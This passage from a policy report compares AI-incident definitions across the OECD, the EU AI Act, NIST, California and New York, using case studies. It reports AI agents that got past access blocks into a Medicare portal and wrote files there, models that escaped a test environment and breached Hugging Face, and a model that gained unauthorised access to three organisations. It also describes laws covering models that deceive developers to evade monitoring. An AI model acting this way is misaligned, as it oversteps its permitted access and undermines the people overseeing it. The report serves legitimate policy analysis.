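- 25 July 2026: OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*
- 28 July 2026: OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*
- 28 July 2026: OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*

Mengesha and colleagues found an even larger gap between entries and events. They searched AIM for US cases from 2024 and 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 85 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, four individual cases remained. From OpenAI's usage figures and some large assumptions, they estimated that about 4 million such conversations took place in the US in 2025. AIM thus overcounts the cases that reach the news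 and misses nearly all the others.

Mengesha and colleagues expect databases like AIM to be biased towards sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people who can make themselves heard. These databases are much less likely to capture a credit-scoring model that quietly gives lower scores to people from certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English.

Rising totals are therefore weak evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous, because they also depend on how many people use AI and how much journalists write about it. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation about AIM, reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of all AI-related events stayed stable. The OECD says on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news. On either account, the total grew because AI news grew. AIM is more useful for finding examples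 and tracking media attention, which is how the OECD used it in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the reports into 14 themes.

### The Medicare portal breach

A breach in Australia in June 2026 is close to the line between incident and hazard. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page. Australian officials said the agent had accessed public and non-public files and written files to an internal server, but that no personal Medicare information was involved. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September and said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patient records, according to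 EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

An AI system was clearly responsible, so the classification depends on whether there was harm. Nobody was injured, and there is no sign that the agent disrupted critical infrastructure. A violation of privacy is hard to establish without personal data, which leaves harm to property as the remaining possibility.

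It makes more sense not to count the cost of responding to an event as harm when deciding whether the event was an incident or a hazard. The government must have spent money on investigating, and the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property, with no minimum amount. But every investigation costs money, so if that spending counted, hardly any investigated near miss would remain a hazard.

A better argument is that the agent wrote files to someone else's server without permission, which interferes with the owner's property even if nothing breaks. On that basis the breach was an AI incident, though a minor one. If the agent had only opened non-public files, calling the breach a hazard would be easier to defend.

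A similar agent that gets past access blocks could plausibly reach health records on another system, and exposing many people's records would be a serious violation of privacy. The breach is therefore also evidence of a serious AI hazard. The OECD's definitions allow it to be both an incident and evidence of a hazard, but AIM gives each event only one label, and "incident" would obscure the risk of greater harm.

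Some of the facts were also uncertain when the story broke. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised. Participants in the 2022 workshops discussed a hazard category that would have included AI systems reasonably suspected of having already caused unidentified incidents. The 2024 definitions do not mention suspected harm, so "hazard" is the closest fit until someone confirms the harm.

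It is unclear how AIM labelled the Medicare breach. One of the OECD's entries on the Hugging Face case treats unauthorised access as harm to property, which suggests that AIM would label the breach an "incident". The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 1707, but its editors did not have to decide whether harm had occurred, because the database also accepts near harms. No news coverage was available to either database when the breach happened. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure on 24 September, fourteen weeks after the agent got in.

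## How far do EU and national rules use the OECD definitions?

The OECD's wording has had little direct effect on binding law. The EU AI Act's definition is very similar, but mostly because the OECD borrowed from drafts of the Act. NIST, the US standards agency, has adopted the OECD's wording more clearly than any other government body, but did so in voluntary guidance. California and New York require AI developers to report some events, but the definition they use shares almost nothing with the OECD's.

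### What the OECD borrowed from the EU

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the OECD's experts discussed their first rough definition of an AI incident. The proposal would have required companies to report any "serious incident", meaning one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to certain harms.

Perset and Aranda list the definition proposed for the Act among their sources for defining both AI incidents and AI hazards, and say that their definition of a serious AI incident "aligns with" it. They reprint the version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. That version does not mention possible harm, so the hazard definition is unlikely to have come from it. The Commission's 2021 wording is a more likely source. The OECD seems to have split that sentence in two, using "leads" for incidents and "might have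 led or might lead" for hazards.

A small difference in wording is consistent with this history. Parliament's March 2024 text and the OECD's definition both refer to disruption of the "management and operation" of critical infrastructure. The final Act has "management or operation", which makes it clear that disrupting either one is enough.

EU lawmakers closely followed the OECD's definition of "AI system", explaining in the AI Act's preamble that they wanted to align with the work of international organisations. The EU and the OECD therefore define an AI system in much the same way, even where their definitions of an incident differ.

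The table compares the two EU texts with the OECD's serious AI incident, in paraphrase.

| | Commission proposal, 2021 | AI Act as adopted, 2024 | OECD serious AI incident, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | An incident | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system | An event, circumstance or series of events involving the development, use or malfunction of AI systems |
| Link to harm | Leads, might have led or might lead, directly or indirectly | Leads, directly or indirectly | Leads, directly or indirectly |
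| Health | Death or serious damage | Death or serious harm | Death or serious harm, including to groups |
| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Outside the definition, but companies had to report malfunctions that breached EU fundamental rights obligations | Any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights |
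| Property and environment | Serious damage | Serious harm | Serious harm |
| Communities | Not listed | Not listed | Serious harm |

### What the EU leaves out

The adopted Act has no equivalent of an AI hazard. Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls gives a heart attack low priority, and a dispatcher notices in time. The OECD would call this a serious AI hazard. It would have been a serious incident under the 2021 proposal, but it is not one under the adopted Act. Article 20 partly fills the gap by requiring a company that learns its high-risk system presents a risk to investigate and inform the authorities. But that duty concerns dangerous systems rather than events, and a company could dismiss a single averted error as a fluke.

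The EU's definition also leaves out harm to communities. If an AI-written rumour turned two ethnic groups in a town against each other without damaging property or breaching anyone's legal rights, it could be a serious incident under the OECD's definition but would not be one under the EU's.

The OECD's definition requires an infringement of rights to be "serious". The Act does not, but it counts only infringements of obligations under EU law. The Act also omits the OECD's references to labour and intellectual property rights, but this matters less because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property and several workers' rights.

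The biggest practical difference is in the scope of the duty to report, not in the definition. Article 73 imposes that duty only for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. If a general-purpose chatbot encourages someone to commit suicide, the case fits the OECD's definition of a serious incident, but Article 73 would not normally apply.

The provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must report a serious incident immediately. The latest possible date depends on the harm, counting from when the provider becomes aware of it:

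- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several EU countries
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) excludes hazards from the category of widespread infringements. The category includes conduct that is only "likely" to harm people's collective interests, but the event must also be a serious incident.

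### What the Commission's guidance takes from the OECD

The OECD's influence is easier to see in the European Commission's draft guidance on serious AI incidents than in the AI Act. The Commission aims to align incident monitoring with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". The guidance quotes the OECD's definitions of an incident and a serious incident in a footnote, and mentions the term "AI hazard". *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) also lists the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework among the initiatives the Commission wants to align with.

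The Commission's draft guidance cites the OECD definition but uses the word "incident" differently. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, such as a misclassification, a drop in accuracy or temporary downtime. For the OECD, an event is an incident only if it leads to harm, whereas an incident in the draft guidance may or may not cause harm. An official who reads about "1,000 AI incidents" will therefore get a very different idea of how much damage AI has done depending on which definition they have in mind.

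The two also differ on misuse, which the OECD includes whether or not it is intentional. The European Commission would limit reporting to harm from a system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and would exclude incidents caused by unexpected use or unexpected user errors. This makes sense for a duty on developers, who can't monitor every strange use of their product. But they could argue that a harmful use was unforeseeable, and the authorities might never hear of the case.

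Elsewhere, the Commission answers questions that the OECD left open, such as what makes a disruption of infrastructure irreversible. Its criteria include physical infrastructure that has to be rebuilt, records that cannot be reliably restored, and a disabled power substation that would take years to replace. By these criteria, the nine-day blackout described earlier would not be irreversible if engineers only had to restart the grid, but it could be if the failure destroyed equipment that is hard to replace. A payments failure would qualify if transaction records were permanently lost. Providers may not know within two days whether a disruption is irreversible, so the Commission wants them to send an initial report while they find out.

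The Commission also considers an incident to have caused harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The incident can cause harm indirectly through a human decision, such as when a doctor gives the wrong treatment after relying on an AI system's faulty reading of a scan.

For serious harm to health, the draft lists conditions such as hospitalisation, impairment of a body function, and psychological disease that stops someone from carrying on with daily life. Damage to property is serious if the item no longer works for its intended purpose and the loss exceeds 5% of the purchase price. A broken €20 toy could meet both conditions, although the Commission also wants assessors to consider the scale and monetary value of the harm. Good thresholds are hard to write, but the draft gives companies more guidance than the word "serious" alone.

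The most important change concerns rights. The Act does not require an infringement to be serious, but under the Commission's draft guidance companies would report only infringements that "significantly interfere" with Charter rights "on a large scale". This brings the clause closer to the OECD's "serious breach", though the requirement of scale makes it narrower. If a facial recognition system led to one innocent person spending a month in jail, this would probably be a serious violation of that person's rights under the OECD's definition, but a single case may not be enough under the draft guidance. The draft is not fully consistent on this point, since one of its examples of indirect harm is a single person who loses a loan because of a faulty credit score.

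AI regulators would rarely receive reports of some harms on the Act's list. Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission applies this limit to AI systems that help run critical infrastructure and to many used in finance. The operator of the blacked-out grid would report the blackout under the EU's cybersecurity and resilience rules. If the system had instead cut power mainly to poor neighbourhoods, its provider would have to report the discrimination under the AI Act. A country that counted only Article 73 reports would miss many events that the OECD calls serious AI incidents.

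The Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025 but did not publish a draft for consultation until 26 September. It had still not published a final version by summer 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, released *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Does Article 73 apply yet?

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect before December 2027. This is because the AI Omnibus, an EU regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the part that determines which systems are high-risk and what their developers must do. That part will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

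Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of technology laws, accordingly lists the reporting duty as in force for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus seems to have brought this duty forward by a year, although it was meant to give companies more time.

The duty applies to high-risk systems, but the rules for classifying them are not yet in effect, so it is hard to see how the duty could work in the meantime. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before those rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers every high-risk system on sale today, although there are later deadlines for systems that public authorities use. The Commission could clarify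 this in its final guidance.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that developed both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, instead of a national authority. Having these reports in one office should make it easier to spot a failure that recurs in several countries.

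### NIST and other governments

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), a voluntary guide to managing the risks of generative AI, came out in July 2024, about two months after the OECD released its definitions. Its definition of an AI incident reproduces the OECD's almost word for word, including all four categories of harm. The overlap is unsurprising because a NIST official co-chaired the OECD's expert group. NIST's definition also includes psychological harm, which the OECD mentions only in a clarification.

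NIST also made a more important change, replacing the OECD's requirement that an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm with the weaker requirement that it "directly or indirectly contributes to" harm. If a man with a long history of depression takes his own life after weeks of conversations with a chatbot that encouraged him, investigators may conclude that the chatbot made things worse without being able to tell whether he would have survived otherwise. His death would be an AI incident under NIST's wording, but it is doubtful that it would count under the Commission's test, which depends on whether the harm would probably have happened anyway.

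The OECD's wording could support either answer, but its 2025 reporting framework lists contributing to harm as a direct link, so in practice the OECD is closer to NIST. "Contributes to" is arguably the better phrase for a system designed for learning from failures, because it avoids a question that often has no answer.

It is hard to find other governments that have clearly adopted the definitions, partly because few had rules that could include them. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

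Another reason is that the OECD's main term, "AI incident", is of little use in reporting laws. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU, California and New York all define a narrower category of event and leave the general word "incident" undefined. A legislature that adopted the OECD's definition would still have to set a minimum level of harm or decide what "serious" means, which is the hardest part of writing such a law.

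According to Sidhu and colleagues, a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase for mandatory reporting builds on the OECD's definition of an AI incident but extends it to near misses. The proposal therefore does not keep the OECD's distinction between actual and possible harm.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident". As Sidhu and colleagues set out, the term covers four kinds of event:

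- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

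Deception counts under the California law even if nobody is hurt, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Such deception would usually be a serious AI hazard in the OECD's terms. California thus requires reports of one narrow type of hazard, while the EU's definition of a serious incident includes no hazards. The California law is much narrower in other respects, and would not normally cover a biased hiring system, a fatal error by a medical device or a wave of sexual deepfakes.

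A developer has 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act originally tied safety incidents to much greater harm, namely the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Legislators later amended the act to use California's definition. The two states therefore share a definition, as the OECD hoped governments would, but it isn't the OECD's.

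### The breach of Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how much the choice of definition matters. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI models got into the site's systems after escaping from an in-house cybersecurity test.

This was an AI incident under the OECD's definitions if unauthorised access counts as harm to property, and the OECD counts it that way in one of its entries on the case. Whether it was a serious incident depends on how much damage the models did. Like the Medicare breach, it was also evidence of a serious AI hazard.

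The definition in California's SB 53 probably does not cover the breach. The developer lost control of its models, which is the type of event the law was meant to address, but there is no sign that anyone died or was injured, and the harm was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The only remaining ground is deception. The exception for evaluations might not apply, because the models were in a cybersecurity test that was not obviously designed to provoke deception. But someone would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI itself and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's law would give the same result.

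In the EU, Article 73 is of little help because the models were not a high-risk system on the market. Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". But the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models, and does not list a cyberattack as a harm in its own right. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, fills part of this gap by asking developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

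Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all. One obvious reason for doubt is that the breach happened during a company's internal testing, while much of the Act concerns products that a company has placed on the market. That would be an unfortunate place to draw the line, since internal testing gave no extra protection to the people whose servers the models broke into.

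OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company did not file a formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems". The AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv noted that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI broke the rule or made a defensible judgement about what it required.

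The AI Office has since asked OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic for information about a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU. A reporting duty with a clear threshold, covering serious hazards as well as serious harm, would have given the Commission much of that information without it having to ask.
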